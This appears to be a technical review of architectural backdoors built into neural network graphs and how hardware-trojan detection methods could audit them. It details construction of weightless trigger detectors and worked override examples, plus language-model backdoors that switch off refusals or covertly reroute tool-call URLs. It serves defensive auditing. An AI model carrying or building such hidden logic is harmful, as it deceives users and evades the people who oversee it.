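# Detecting backdoors built into neural network graphs with methods from hardware trojan detection

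## Hidden logic in chips and in model files

A trained neural network usually reaches its users as a file containing its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. In many formats, the file also contains the model graph, which specifies the operations that turn the model's input into its output and how those operations connect. Whoever prepares the file can add operations to this graph. A few added operations can form what security researchers call an architectural backdoor, which stays inactive on every ordinary input and changes the output only when a chosen pattern appears.

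A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit that usually stays inactive until a rare condition occurs. It is very similar to a backdoor built into a neural network's graph, and chip designers have worked on detecting such trojans for about twenty years. Circuits and model graphs are both long lists of simple operations wired together, so the same detection methods might also work on model files. Whether they do depends a good deal on what a model file contains and what there is to compare it with.

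### What a model file contains

File formats differ in how much of the model they carry. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, sorted the formats of five widely used machine-learning frameworks. Some files hold everything needed to rebuild the model, while others hold only the weights, and the user has to supply the model definition separately. Some formats also store program code, while others describe the model purely as data. PyTorch, a common framework, saves whole models with Python's pickle mechanism, which can run arbitrary code when a user opens the file. The safetensors format removes that danger by storing nothing executable (*CryptoTensors*, 2025). It holds only tensors (arrays of numbers) and a header, so the graph has to come from a software library or from code that accompanies the model.

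ONNX is an open file format that stores a model graph together with its weights, and it is the most convenient format for an auditor. According to the ONNX specification, the graph is a list of nodes. Each node calls one operator, such as matrix multiplication, addition or comparison, and lists the names of the values it reads and produces. Two nodes are connected when an output name of one is also an input name of the other. Each node must come after the nodes it depends on, so the graph cannot contain cycles. The weights are stored in a separate list of named tensors, and large ones may be stored in a separate file.

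In this format, an operator can hold a whole graph as one of its settings, and a model can define its own functions, each with a small graph inside. An auditor who lists only the top-level nodes will miss whatever these inner graphs contain.

Digregorio and colleagues note that an ONNX graph can contain only a limited set of predefined operators. This restriction makes it much harder to insert a hidden program that takes over the user's computer. It does little to prevent a backdoor made of additions and comparisons, because the format allows those operators.

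Scanners on public model hubs can also miss hidden logic. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosts over 2.1 million models and checks uploads for malware and suspicious pickle contents. For *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), researchers uploaded several language models in the GGUF format with malicious chat templates. A chat template is a short piece of text with its own control flow that arranges a conversation before the model reads it. The documented example passed the platform's security scan without a warning. A chat template is not part of the model graph, but the experiment shows how logic can pass when a scanner treats it as configuration. The paper also notes that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or provenance (a verifiable record of who made a file, from what and with which tools).

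### Backdoors in the data, the weights and the graph

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) defines a neural network backdoor as hidden, unauthorised functionality that an attacker can activate with a trigger. The trigger is an input pattern or internal condition, and the payload is what the backdoor does once activated.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding marked examples to the training data, from which the network learns a false association, or by editing the weights directly. Both methods change the weights and leave the graph unchanged. An architectural backdoor is hidden behaviour built into the graph itself. Part of the graph, the trigger detector, computes whether the trigger is present, and other operators feed the result back into the main computation.

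A backdoor in a network's architecture can survive changes to the weights that remove other backdoors. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compared three attacks: poisoned data, hand-edited weights and a modified architecture. All three worked when the user ran the model as delivered. The researchers then took a classifier trained on German traffic signs and trained it further (fine-tuning) on Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor vanished after one pass through the new data and the poisoned-data backdoor faded slowly, while the architectural one remained. In the hardest test, they discarded all the weights and retrained the network on face images. Only the architectural backdoor still reduced the model's accuracy to chance when the trigger appeared. Retraining replaces the weights but not the connections, so it cannot remove a malicious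 route built into the connections.

A backdoor can also be entirely in the weights, so no audit of the graph can rule out every backdoor. *(A)iSpy* (2026) compares a clean and an attacked ONNX version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Both have the same 49 nodes in the same order, the same number of weight tensors and a file size of 42.65 MB. The attack changes only the values of the weights, so someone reading the graph would find nothing wrong. Graph inspection therefore complements the much larger literature on backdoors in weights but cannot replace it.

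### Hardware trojans and how engineers look for them

Engineers describe a digital circuit as a netlist, the list of its logic gates and the wires between them. A hardware trojan adds to or alters that circuit, and it too consists of a trigger and a payload. *MERO*, an early paper on testing for trojans by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, gives an example in which the circuit malfunctions only when three internal signals take the values 0, 1 and 1 at the same moment. Each signal is a rare node, a point that seldom takes one of its possible values in normal use, and the combination is usually rarer still. In another of the paper's examples, a three-bit counter advances each time a certain condition holds and causes the malfunction at a particular count. The payload can be as small as one extra gate that inverts a signal once the trigger is true, as in an example from Pan and Mishra's *Design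 of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*.

Testing for every possible trojan is infeasible even in small circuits. Chakraborty and colleagues considered a benchmark circuit of only 451 gates and assumed that a trojan has at most four trigger nodes and one payload. Even with these limits, about a hundred billion distinct trojans are possible.

Many people have the opportunity to insert a hardware trojan, because a chip passes through specification, design, fabrication, testing and assembly, often at different companies. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) describes several routes. A few lines hidden in a large design program could add a trojan to every circuit it produces, a block of circuitry bought from another firm could contain one, and a factory could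 alter some or all of the chips. A trojan written into the specification is especially hard to find, because every later version inherits it and so none of them can serve as a clean reference.

Engineers have four classic ways of looking:

- Comparison with a trusted reference sets the suspect chip or design against one known to be clean, which hardware engineers call a golden reference.
- Logic testing feeds the circuit with inputs, ideally ones that push rare nodes to their rare values, and checks what comes out.
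- Side-channel measurement looks for traces of extra circuitry in a by-product of computation, such as running time, power use or electromagnetic emission.
- Formal checking proves a property for every allowed input, for instance that two designs always give the same output (equivalence checking) or that one input cannot affect a given output in any way (non-interference).

In practice, nearly all of these methods use a trusted reference. Dubrova and colleagues describe side-channel analysis as comparing a chip's signals with those of a golden chip, and the test generator in *MERO* starts from a netlist known to be free of trojans. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) also lists dependence on a reference among the main weaknesses of formal methods.

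*COVERT* (2026), a paper on off-the-shelf processors, states that existing detection methods need at least one of three things: a golden design, open access to the suspect design, or the freedom to modify the design so that it is easier to check. A model auditor has open access and can modify a copy at will, but seldom has a golden design.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The basic terms of the two fields line up as follows.

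| In a chip | In a model file | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gate | Operator | One basic step of the computation |
| Netlist | Model graph | The full list of steps and connections |
| Rare node | Rarely active value | A place where a trigger can stay quiet during tests |
| Trigger circuit | Trigger detector | Computes whether the trigger is present |
| Chip specification | Declared architecture, such as "ResNet-18" | A statement of what ought to be there |
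| Golden chip or netlist | A copy of the same model from a trusted source | Something clean to compare with |
| Circuit block bought from another firm | Pretrained component, such as a text encoder | An outsider's work inside a larger system |

In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) already explicitly compared backdoors in a network's weights to hardware trojans. They also conjectured in passing that existing hardware detection methods could be applied to trojans built into a network's topology, but their own experiments concerned weights. The main obstacle they named is that the buyer of a network could not have designed it, so there is "no golden 'chip' available to compare against".

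According to Pan and Mishra, a major difference between the two kinds of trojan is that a backdoored model mainly gives wrong predictions, while a trojan in a chip can also leak secrets or shut a system down. Architectural backdoors have since narrowed that gap. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built backdoors that exploit batching, the practice of processing several users' requests together. An attacker whose request is in the same batch as another user's can read or overwrite that user's results.

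Some more fundamental differences make a model file easier to audit than a chip. Reading a finished chip means stripping it layer by layer and photographing each layer, which destroys the chip and, according to Chakraborty and colleagues, can take months for a single specimen. An auditor can open a model graph in a free viewer. The graph is also much shorter. Popryho and colleagues put production netlists at a million to a hundred million gates, while the ResNet-18 file has 49 nodes. A single node may stand for millions of multiplications, so these counts are a poor measure of computation, but they roughly indicate how much there is to read.

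Testing is also easier in a model graph, because the auditor can declare any intermediate value an extra output and look at it. In a chip, the tester must activate the trojan and also make its effect reach an output where someone can observe it. These differences put the auditor in much the same position as an engineer who has bought a circuit block with its netlist and must decide whether to build it in. The hardware methods designed for that situation are the most promising ones to borrow. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026), a paper on detecting trojans in large circuits, points out that side-channel methods mostly target changes made during manufacturing, which makes them less promising here.

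An ONNX graph also keeps no memory between runs, so the same input always gives the same output unless the graph contains operators that generate random numbers. A trojan that counts events over weeks, like the three-bit counter above, would have to store its count outside the graph. This is possible when the surrounding software feeds stored values back to the model, as it does with a language model's cache of the text so far. But those values pass through declared inputs and outputs, so the auditor at least knows where to look.

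Rare signals are harder to define in a model graph than in a chip. A gate's output is 0 or 1, so an auditor can define a rare node by setting a limit on the probability of one of those values. Chakraborty and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 in their main comparison. Most values in a model graph are tensors of real numbers, and almost any exact value of a 32-bit number is rare. The auditor therefore has to decide which event to count, such as a value exceeding some threshold. A badly chosen event will either flag everything or miss the trigger. The hardware definition applies directly to comparison operators, which produce true-or-false tensors, but a trigger detector need not contain any. Langford and colleagues built theirs from ordinary components, such as activation functions, that only approximate logic gates.

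The most serious difference is that a trained model has no specification, only test scores. A chip's specification states the right output for a given input, so any deviation is a fault. Liu and colleagues pointed out that users tolerate occasional mistakes from a neural network, so a wrong answer does not prove tampering. Test scores do not reveal a backdoor either. In one of the experiments by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, a clean image classifier was right on 81.4% of the test images and the version with an architectural backdoor on 80.2%. Few buyers would reject a model over that difference. With the trigger in the picture, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 10.0%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

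A model's declared architecture is a weak substitute for a trusted reference design. Langford and colleagues found that the ResNet-18 code on PyTorch's hub differs from the design in the original paper, and that a popular community version differs from both. Users expect such deviations and seldom check them. An unexplained operator may be a trigger detector, but it may just as well be a speed improvement or a leftover from file conversion.

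This weakens formal checking in particular. According to *ADVERSARIAL*, formal methods can do without a golden reference only if the specification captures all allowed behaviour, and nobody can write such a specification for face recognition. It is still possible to state narrower requirements that don't depend on a definition of the correct answer, for example that one user's request must not influence another user's answer.

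### The auditor's position

In a fitting example from Langford and colleagues, the operator of a private road downloads a model that reads number plates and fine-tunes it on local pictures. The model's publisher often uses the road and has built in a backdoor that makes it output a wrong number whenever a certain sticker is next to the plate. The operator hires someone to check the system.

The auditor has a downloaded model file and can inspect every operator and weight, run the model on any input, and change a copy to see what happens. The auditor has no training records and cannot contact the maker to ask why a strange branch is there. The task is to decide whether the graph contains hidden logic and, if it does, to identify the operators involved. If the checks find nothing, the auditor should be able to say which kinds of hidden logic they would have caught.

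The attacker acts before the victim downloads the model. Küchler and colleagues consider an attacker who is someone in the model supply chain, an insider at the developer, or a hosting provider that tampers with the models it serves. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) assumes an attacker who never touches the user's data, prompts or servers. The attacker hides the backdoor in a shared component, such as a text encoder, and every service that reuses the component inherits it. Langford and colleagues restrict the attacker further, to changing the model definition using common components. They also assume a fairly careful victim, who tests the model's accuracy, looks for obvious code violations and runs the model in a sandbox. These precautions don't stop a backdoor made of ordinary operators.

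Küchler and colleagues assume that the compiler, which translates the graph into instructions for a particular machine, does so faithfully. A malicious compiler could add a backdoor after the audit. The processor that runs the network could also contain a malicious circuit, as in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). The model file would then be clean, and the auditor would have to search the chip instead.

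## How a backdoor is built into a model graph

In June 2022, Bober-Irizar and colleagues presented the first backdoor designed to be part of a network's architecture and survive retraining. Later researchers made such backdoors more exact, extended them to language models and put them into finished ONNX files. All of these backdoors add operators that the model's task does not require, and auditors look for those operators.

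### An extra path from the input

An image classifier passes a picture through many layers. If the user is going to retrain the model, an attacker cannot predict how the first few layers will transform the picture, because retraining changes their weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore added a second connection that carries the original picture straight to a late pooling layer (a layer that shrinks its input by averaging over regions). There, a trigger detector computes a number from the raw pixels, and the graph adds this number to the layer's normal output. On ordinary pictures the detector should give zero, which leaves the output unchanged. When the trigger is present, the detector gives a very large number that swamps the values the remaining layers work with.

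The paper's first detector was designed to detect a small white square. It applied a steep exponential function to each pixel, which at the paper's settings turns a white pixel into about 224, a mid-grey one into 0 and a black one into about 0.01. It then took the minimum over each 3-by-3-pixel region, so only solid white blocks remained. But ordinary pictures also contain white areas that can cause false alarms during training. This is a problem for the attacker because, if the detector fires often enough, the network can learn a second function that cancels it.

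The improved detector looks for a black-and-white checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels:

```
A = avgpool((e^(βx) − δ)^α) × avgpool((e^(−βx) − δ)^α)
```

Here x is the picture, with pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white), avgpool averages over a small region, and α, β and δ are fixed numbers. The first factor is large when the region contains white pixels, and the second is large when it contains black ones. With the settings of the simpler detector, a checkerboard would give a product of about 12,000 and a solid white block about 2. The formula detects only that pure white and pure black lie close together, not how the pixels are arranged. It contains no weights, so training cannot change it.

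On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, this checkerboard cut the backdoored model's accuracy to chance. It lowered a clean model's accuracy only from 81.4% to 77.8%, so the pattern does little harm by itself. These figures come from the best of 50 trained models, chosen on the assumption that an attacker would also publish the best one. In the retraining test on celebrity faces, the trigger made the model label every example shown "Will Smith".

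The attacker could not choose that label, because it depended on the new weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also built a targeted version that connects the detector to a single output. This version produced the chosen class every time, even after retraining from scratch, but it needs an unusual output layer that is much easier to spot.

An automated search over architectures also found backdoors, but they had too little effect to matter, and fine-tuning removed nearly all of them within a few passes through the data. In these experiments, a durable backdoor needed a deliberate structure with a direct route from the input and a detector without trainable weights, both of which are visible in the graph.

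A checkerboard in the corner of a picture is also visible to anyone who looks at the inputs. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a trigger that changes each pixel by at most 1 on the usual 0–255 scale. The changes make almost all pixel values even after scaling and rounding. An added branch in a ResNet-18 classifier counts the even values and outputs a large number once the count passes a threshold. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 81% to 41% when pictures from five of the ten classes carried the trigger, which is about what one would expect if the model got nearly all of those pictures wrong.

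This trigger is fragile, because a common preprocessing step shifts the pixel values and destroys the pattern. Ma and colleagues needed an extra search step to make the trigger work again. Their trigger is invisible in the picture, but the graph still contains a path from the input to a late layer. That path includes a multiplication by 10,000, a rounding step and a cosine, which are all unusual in an image classifier.

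### Logic gates without weights

The checkerboard detector recognises one kind of pattern, and only roughly. Langford and colleagues showed in 2024 how a graph can detect any chosen pattern exactly. They built logic gates from ordinary operators, starting with NAND, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. NAND gates can be combined to make every other logic gate, so a graph that can compute NAND can compute any condition on a set of true-or-false values.

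Their simplest version needs only addition, subtraction and the sign operator, which gives 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number:

```
NOT x    = 1 − x
x NAND y = sign((1 − x) + (1 − y))
```

| x | y | (1 − x) + (1 − y) | x NAND y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gate has no trainable parameters, so retraining doesn't change the function it computes. It can also be built in many other ways. Langford and colleagues ran a random search over common operators and found 1,067 exact NAND gates made from four operations, and 7,709 more with a small error. Some combine cosines, tangents and activation functions and don't look like logic gates, so an auditor who searches only for sign operators will miss them.

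### A small worked example

Suppose a model reads four input values, a, b, c and d, each of them 0 or 1. One of the code listings by Langford and colleagues contains a detector that computes "a and not b and not c and not d". (The listing's caption gives a different pattern, but this is the one the code computes.) An AND gate is a NAND gate followed by NOT, and the detector uses three of them:

```
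p = a AND (NOT b)
q = (NOT c) AND (NOT d)
v = p AND q
```

For the input 1, 0, 0, 0, both p and q are 1, so v is 1 and the backdoor is active. For 1, 1, 0, 0, NOT b is 0, which makes p, and therefore v, equal to 0. Of the sixteen possible inputs, only 1, 0, 0, 0 gives v = 1. The full detector uses eighteen operators: twelve subtractions, three additions and three sign operations. If the inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, the same operators give v = 1 only when a is exactly 1 and the other three are exactly 0.

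The model then has to act on v. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The backdoored model first subtracts the highest score from all the scores, which does not affect the ranking. It then changes the score of class 0:

```
new score of class 0 = score of class 0 − (lowest score − 1) × v
```

With three classes and scores of 2, 5 and 3, the steps look like this:

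| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 | 5 | 3 | Class 1 |
| After subtracting the highest | −3 | 0 | −2 | Class 1 |
| Final scores if v = 0 | −3 | 0 | −2 | Class 1 |
| Final scores if v = 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | Class 0 |

This override works for any weights. The score of class 0 cannot be lower than the lowest score, so its new value is at least 1 when v is 1. All the other scores are 0 or less, so class 0 always has the highest score.

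Printing this model's list of layers in PyTorch shows two ordinary layers and a dropout layer, which is used only in training. The gates do not appear because they are arithmetic in the code that connects the layers. To find them, the auditor has to look at the graph of individual operators.

### Detect, carry, integrate

According to Langford and colleagues, every successful architectural backdoor must detect the trigger, carry the resulting signal to a later point in the network, and integrate the signal into the main computation. In the worked example, the gates detect the trigger, the value v carries the signal, and the change to the score of class 0 integrates it.

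Each task leaves the attacker some choice:

- The detector may consist of operators alone, or it may also use constants stored in the graph, such as a copy of the trigger pattern.
- The signal may travel on a separate path, share the path of the normal data, or alternate between the two (an interleaved path).
- The effect may be targeted, which means that it forces one particular output, or untargeted, which means that it only spoils the result.

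These choices give twelve types (2 × 3 × 2). Separate paths are the easiest to see in a drawing of the graph. Langford and colleagues expect interleaved paths to be very difficult to find, because the detector is spread over several places and the signal changes form on the way. Interleaved paths are also harder to build. A targeted attack on a shared path is even harder to build, because the signal has to remain meaningful after passing through the network's own layers.

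Langford and colleagues implemented all twelve types in ResNet-18 and trained the models on CIFAR-10. Every type reached 100% attack success without any loss of accuracy on clean pictures. Half of them needed nine or fewer extra lines of code, and most added only a few percent to the running time. All these experiments used the checkerboard trigger, inserted digitally into small pictures, so they show that the mechanism works reliably but not that a sticker photographed in bad light would activate the backdoor.

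In another test, each backdoored model and a clean one were trained from the same random starting point, with every source of randomness fixed. Their trained weights were identical bit for bit. An exact detector outputs zero on all the training data, so the extra branch doesn't affect what the network learns. Comparing the weights would not reveal the backdoor, because the models differ only in their graphs.

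For the same reason, an attacker can add a detector to a network that someone else has trained. Langford and colleagues loaded the weights of a clean ResNet-18, which classified 92.96% of the test images correctly, into graphs with deliberately imprecise detectors. Accuracy fell to 90.76% in the worst case and barely changed in most cases.

The 2022 backdoor was not certain to survive retraining, because the network could learn to cancel it. Langford and colleagues give a construction that is certain to survive if its trigger detector is exact. Let f(x) be the model's normal output and d(x) a detector that outputs 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The backdoored model outputs f(x) × (1 − d(x)), which is zero for every triggered input, whatever the weights are. The network also learns nothing from training on triggered examples, because the zero blocks the error signal that would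 normally adjust the weights.

This guarantee covers changes to the weights but not to the graph around them. Langford and colleagues also tested what they call a weight sandbox, which adds a small trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first layer distorts the trigger before it reaches the detector. In their tests, this disrupted the backdoors with little loss of accuracy but left the malicious operators in the graph.

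A detector that must survive retraining has to read values whose meaning the attacker knows in advance. These can be the raw input, the model's final output, or the output of a component that the user will not retrain. In a version of the image classifier GoogLeNet, for instance, Langford and colleagues hid a detector that reads only the model's class scores. In most networks, such values are available in only a few places, so an auditor can start there.

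### From research code to finished model files

The experiments described so far concern image classifiers. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024) applied the idea to models that classify text. It adds a module that uses random noise to degrade the model's answers when the trigger appears in the text. In the paper's tests on five datasets, the backdoor survived fine-tuning and retraining.

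Also in 2024, the security company HiddenLayer described ShadowLogic, a family of backdoors that an attacker adds directly to a finished model file, without any training. HiddenLayer demonstrated the technique on three kinds of model, using ONNX files.

The first backdoored model was a ResNet image classifier. The added branch checked the three colour channels for pure red pixels and, if it found any, pushed the output towards one class. The model labelled all eleven test pictures with a red square as "tench", a kind of fish, but labelled the same pictures correctly without the square. In a second version, which needed no special input, the added operators changed the answer to "Pomeranian" whenever the model recognised a German shepherd.

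The second model was YOLO, which finds and labels several objects in a video frame. The backdoored version stopped reporting a person whenever it also detected a cup. The trigger is a pair of everyday objects, so the attacker does not have to manipulate the picture.

The third was Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. When the prompt contained a secret word, the model output a fixed sentence chosen by the attacker. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and runs the whole graph once for each token, so the backdoor has to keep a record between runs that it is active. It does this by writing a marker into the model's cache of the text so far. An auditor can therefore look for operators that write fixed values to that cache.

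*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) used the technique to switch off a language model's refusals. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal values largely determines whether it refuses a harmful request. The backdoored graph stores a vector for this direction and applies it only after a secret phrase appears. The unmodified Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 models complied with none of a standard set of harmful requests. With the backdoor active, the attack succeeded on 62% of the requests for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama 3.2. These rates are well below the 100% in the image experiments, probably because the payload shifts the model's behaviour instead of setting its output directly.

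HiddenLayer stated in its first report that ShadowLogic backdoors persist through fine-tuning but described no test of this. Ring and Divyanshu (2025) tested the claim in *Persistent Backdoors*, using a small network that detects whether a person is in the picture. To compare a backdoor in the graph with one they had trained into the weights, they fine-tuned both models on clean data.

| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures | Trigger success |
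|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Backdoor in the graph | 76.8% | 100% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Backdoor in the weights | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Even the clean model in the first row gave the answer the attacker wanted on 36.2% of the pictures with the trigger, simply by making mistakes. After fine-tuning, shown in the last row, the backdoor in the weights did no better than that, so it had in effect disappeared. Fine-tuning did not affect the backdoor in the graph. That backdoor also kept working after Ring and Divyanshu converted the model from PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT, a format for fast execution on Nvidia chips, because a faithful converter preserves everything the graph computes, including the backdoor.

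This evidence comes from one small image model. Schulz and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on their language models and only consider it plausible that their backdoor would survive it. Survival is less certain for a vector tied to a model's internal values than for a detector that reads raw pixels, because fine-tuning can change what those internal values mean.

The most recent version targets tool calls, the structured commands a language model writes to make other software fetch a web page or query a database. *Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026) modified an ONNX version of Microsoft's Phi-4. When the model is about to write a web address inside a tool call, the added operators change the address so that the request goes through the attacker's server. The server records the request and forwards it to the real destination. The user gets the expected page, and the model's visible reply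 still shows the original address.

The trigger is something the model does in normal work rather than a secret word, so a filter that searches prompts for suspicious phrases would find nothing. A test that compares the requested address with the one fetched would expose the backdoor at once. Another clue is the attacker's address, which is stored in the file as a sequence of tokens. Divyanshu demonstrated the attack on examples but reported no success rate.

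The payload in this case is a redirected command. Other payloads differ even more from the wrong labels of the early experiments. For example, the backdoors by Küchler and colleagues leak data between users in the same batch.

### Explicit branches and arithmetic conditions

Each of these backdoors contains a condition that changes the model's behavior when the trigger is present. The condition can take several forms in the graph, and a method that finds one form may miss another.

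The most obvious form is a control-flow operator. ONNX's *If* operator holds two inner graphs and runs one of them, depending on a single true-or-false value. HiddenLayer's YOLO backdoor and the tool-call backdoor in Phi-4 both use an if statement of this kind. The operator's name is visible in the file, but the malicious steps may be inside the inner graphs. Because the condition is a single value, an *If* operator makes one decision for a whole batch of inputs.

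Arithmetic can have the same effect without any branch. The clearest description comes from a precursor of the architectural backdoor, which Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, designed for models inside finished mobile apps. Their graph computes both the normal output and the attacker's output on every run. The detector's result becomes a number m, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and the graph combines the two outputs:

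```
output = m × (attacker's output) + (1 − m) × (normal output)
```

One of the two terms is always zero. The graph contains only multiplications, additions and other common operators, and all of them run every time.

Li and colleagues used a small trained network as the detector instead of logic gates, which makes it more tolerant. In photographs taken by 30 volunteers, it correctly detected whether a warning icon on a phone screen was present 93.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% for a handwritten letter and 81.0% for a face mask. Unlike an exact detector, it sometimes fires by mistake, which lowered the accuracy of the five models they attacked by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. A trigger that works in the physical world therefore slightly reduces test accuracy, but few users would notice the drop.

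In a third form, between these two, a selection operator receives two finished results and passes on one of them. The backdoored person detector works this way. The Phi-3 backdoor with the fixed sentence does something similar, using the condition as an index into a list of two outputs.

| Form of the condition | What the auditor sees | What runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If* operator | A named branch with two inner graphs | Only the chosen branch | YOLO, Phi-4 tool calls |
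| Selection | Two results that meet at one operator | Both alternatives | Person detector, Phi-3 fixed sentence |
| Arithmetic | Ordinary additions and multiplications | Everything | Worked example, ResNet with red pixels, *DeepPayload* |

An attacker can switch the condition from one form to another. Schulz and colleagues say in their introduction that they disguised the condition as a matrix multiplication, one of the most common operators in any language model. Their detailed description, however, has an explicit *If* operator. A search for *If* operators would find only the explicit version. To find the disguised version, an auditor has to work out what the operators compute.

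## Comparing a model with a trusted reference

An auditor who has a clean copy of the same model can skip most of that work, because only the operators missing from the clean copy need an explanation. The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger or activate the backdoor. It also doesn't matter whether the attacker used an *If* operator or disguised the condition as a matrix multiplication, since either addition would be missing from the clean graph. *Dynamic FPGA Detection and Protection of Hardware Trojan* (Alanwar, Aboelnaga and colleagues, 2016) describes comparison with a trusted design as the most common way to detect hardware trojans.

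### How engineers compare chips

Dubrova and colleagues describe the classic procedure, in which engineers compare layer-by-layer pictures of a suspect chip with those of a golden chip. The reference can also be the design file that the chip company sent to the factory.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, compares four real chips with their design files. One team introduced ten small differences between each chip and its file, and another team had to find them. Together the chips contained 3.41 million cells (small standard circuits, such as a single logic gate), of which 40 differed from the design files.

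The searching team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the exposed cells with an electron microscope. Software joined the pictures, lined them up with the coordinates in the design file and cut out an image of every cell. Where the file listed only filler, which contains no logic, the software looked for the metal contacts of a working cell. It compared each remaining cell with a reference image of the type named in the file.

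| Chip generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and needed only two to five hours of computing per chip. All three misses were replaced cells on the chip with the smallest features.

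Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, later analysed the same images with a better matching method and detected every change. But they also found pairs of cells that do opposite things and look the same in the images, including five pairs in the 28 nm technology. In a processor design based on that technology, swapping two such cells made every privilege check succeed, so any program could reach protected memory. Designers can prevent this attack with almost no overhead by avoiding the look-alike cells.

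Imaging destroys the chip, so engineers can check only a few samples and may miss a trojan if the factory altered only some of the chips. A trojan that alters only the chemical treatment of a few transistors is also expensive to detect. It leaves the wiring unchanged, so engineers must image the treated layer, and Dubrova and colleagues cite an estimate that good images of that layer cost 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer.

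The reference must also be clean. Both imaging studies assume that the design file contains no trojan. A trojan added at an earlier stage would be in both the file and the chip, so the two would match. Alanwar and colleagues point out that a company that buys a circuit block from another firm has no trusted version to compare it with. Someone who downloads a model is usually in the same position.

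### Comparing two model graphs

When a clean copy does exist, the auditor can compare operators and numbers exactly, without dust or blurred pictures. The first check is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents. If the hashes of the two files match, the files are identical and the comparison is over. If they differ, the auditor can proceed in four steps:

1. Put both graphs in a standard form. The auditor unpacks any functions the model defines for itself and applies the same clean-up to both graphs. The default passes in sdpython's *graph builder*, a tool for constructing ONNX graphs, are a good model. They remove nodes that nothing uses and nodes that pass a value on unchanged, compute constant parts in advance and merge duplicate constants. A correct clean-up cannot remove a working trigger detector, because the detector's result depends on the input and affects the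 output.
2. Match the operators and connections. onnx-diagnostic's *compare* command treats each graph as a sequence of inputs, stored tensors, nodes and outputs, and finds the alignment with the smallest total difference. Its printed result gives each node's operator, data type, shape and output name but not its inputs, so the auditor has to check the connections separately.
3. List everything that has no match. The list should include rewired connections, changed settings and changed constants as well as added operators.
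4. Explain each difference. An explanation names the conversion step that caused the difference and confirms that the old and new operators compute the same thing.

Another tool, DiffONNX, which PyPI lists as *Diff your ONNXs*, compares nodes, connections and stored tensors and calculates similarity scores between 0 and 1. Relying on these scores in an audit is risky because a few added operators may hardly change the score of a large graph. The tool's documentation advises against simplifying models before comparing them, since simplification renames or removes nodes and makes them harder to match. An auditor who needs to convert models to a standard form should therefore keep the original files and trace every unexplained operator back to them.

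In the four-input model from the worked example, the backdoor has 18 operators in the detector, six more that change the scores, and a few that pick out single values.

| Clean graph | Suspect graph | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Four inputs | The same | Match |
| Two layers | The same | Match |
| Nothing | 18 operators that turn the inputs into one value, v | None |
| Nothing | Find the highest score and subtract it from all scores | Possibly harmless |
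| Nothing | Four operators that change the score of class 0, depending on v | None |
| Output comes from the second layer | Output comes from the changed scores | None |

Subtracting the highest score looks harmless by itself, because many models do it to avoid very large numbers before turning scores into probabilities. An auditor who explains each added operator separately might therefore approve part of the backdoor. Following each connected group of added operators from start to end is safer. Here, the group leads from the raw input to the score of a single class, which no ordinary clean-up or speed improvement would require. The auditor can then try all sixteen inputs to find the one that activates the backdoor.

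### Differences with honest causes

The list of differences can be long even if nobody has tampered with the model. ONNX Runtime, a common program for running ONNX models, rewrites the graph by default before running it. It computes constant parts in advance (constant folding), removes redundant operators, merges neighbouring operators (fusion) and rearranges data to suit the processor. In onnx-diagnostic's example, a convolution and the activation function after it become one operator called FusedConv.

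Fusion can also change the stored numbers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example from TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks:

```
before:  ((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0
after:   0.1 × x + 0.2
```

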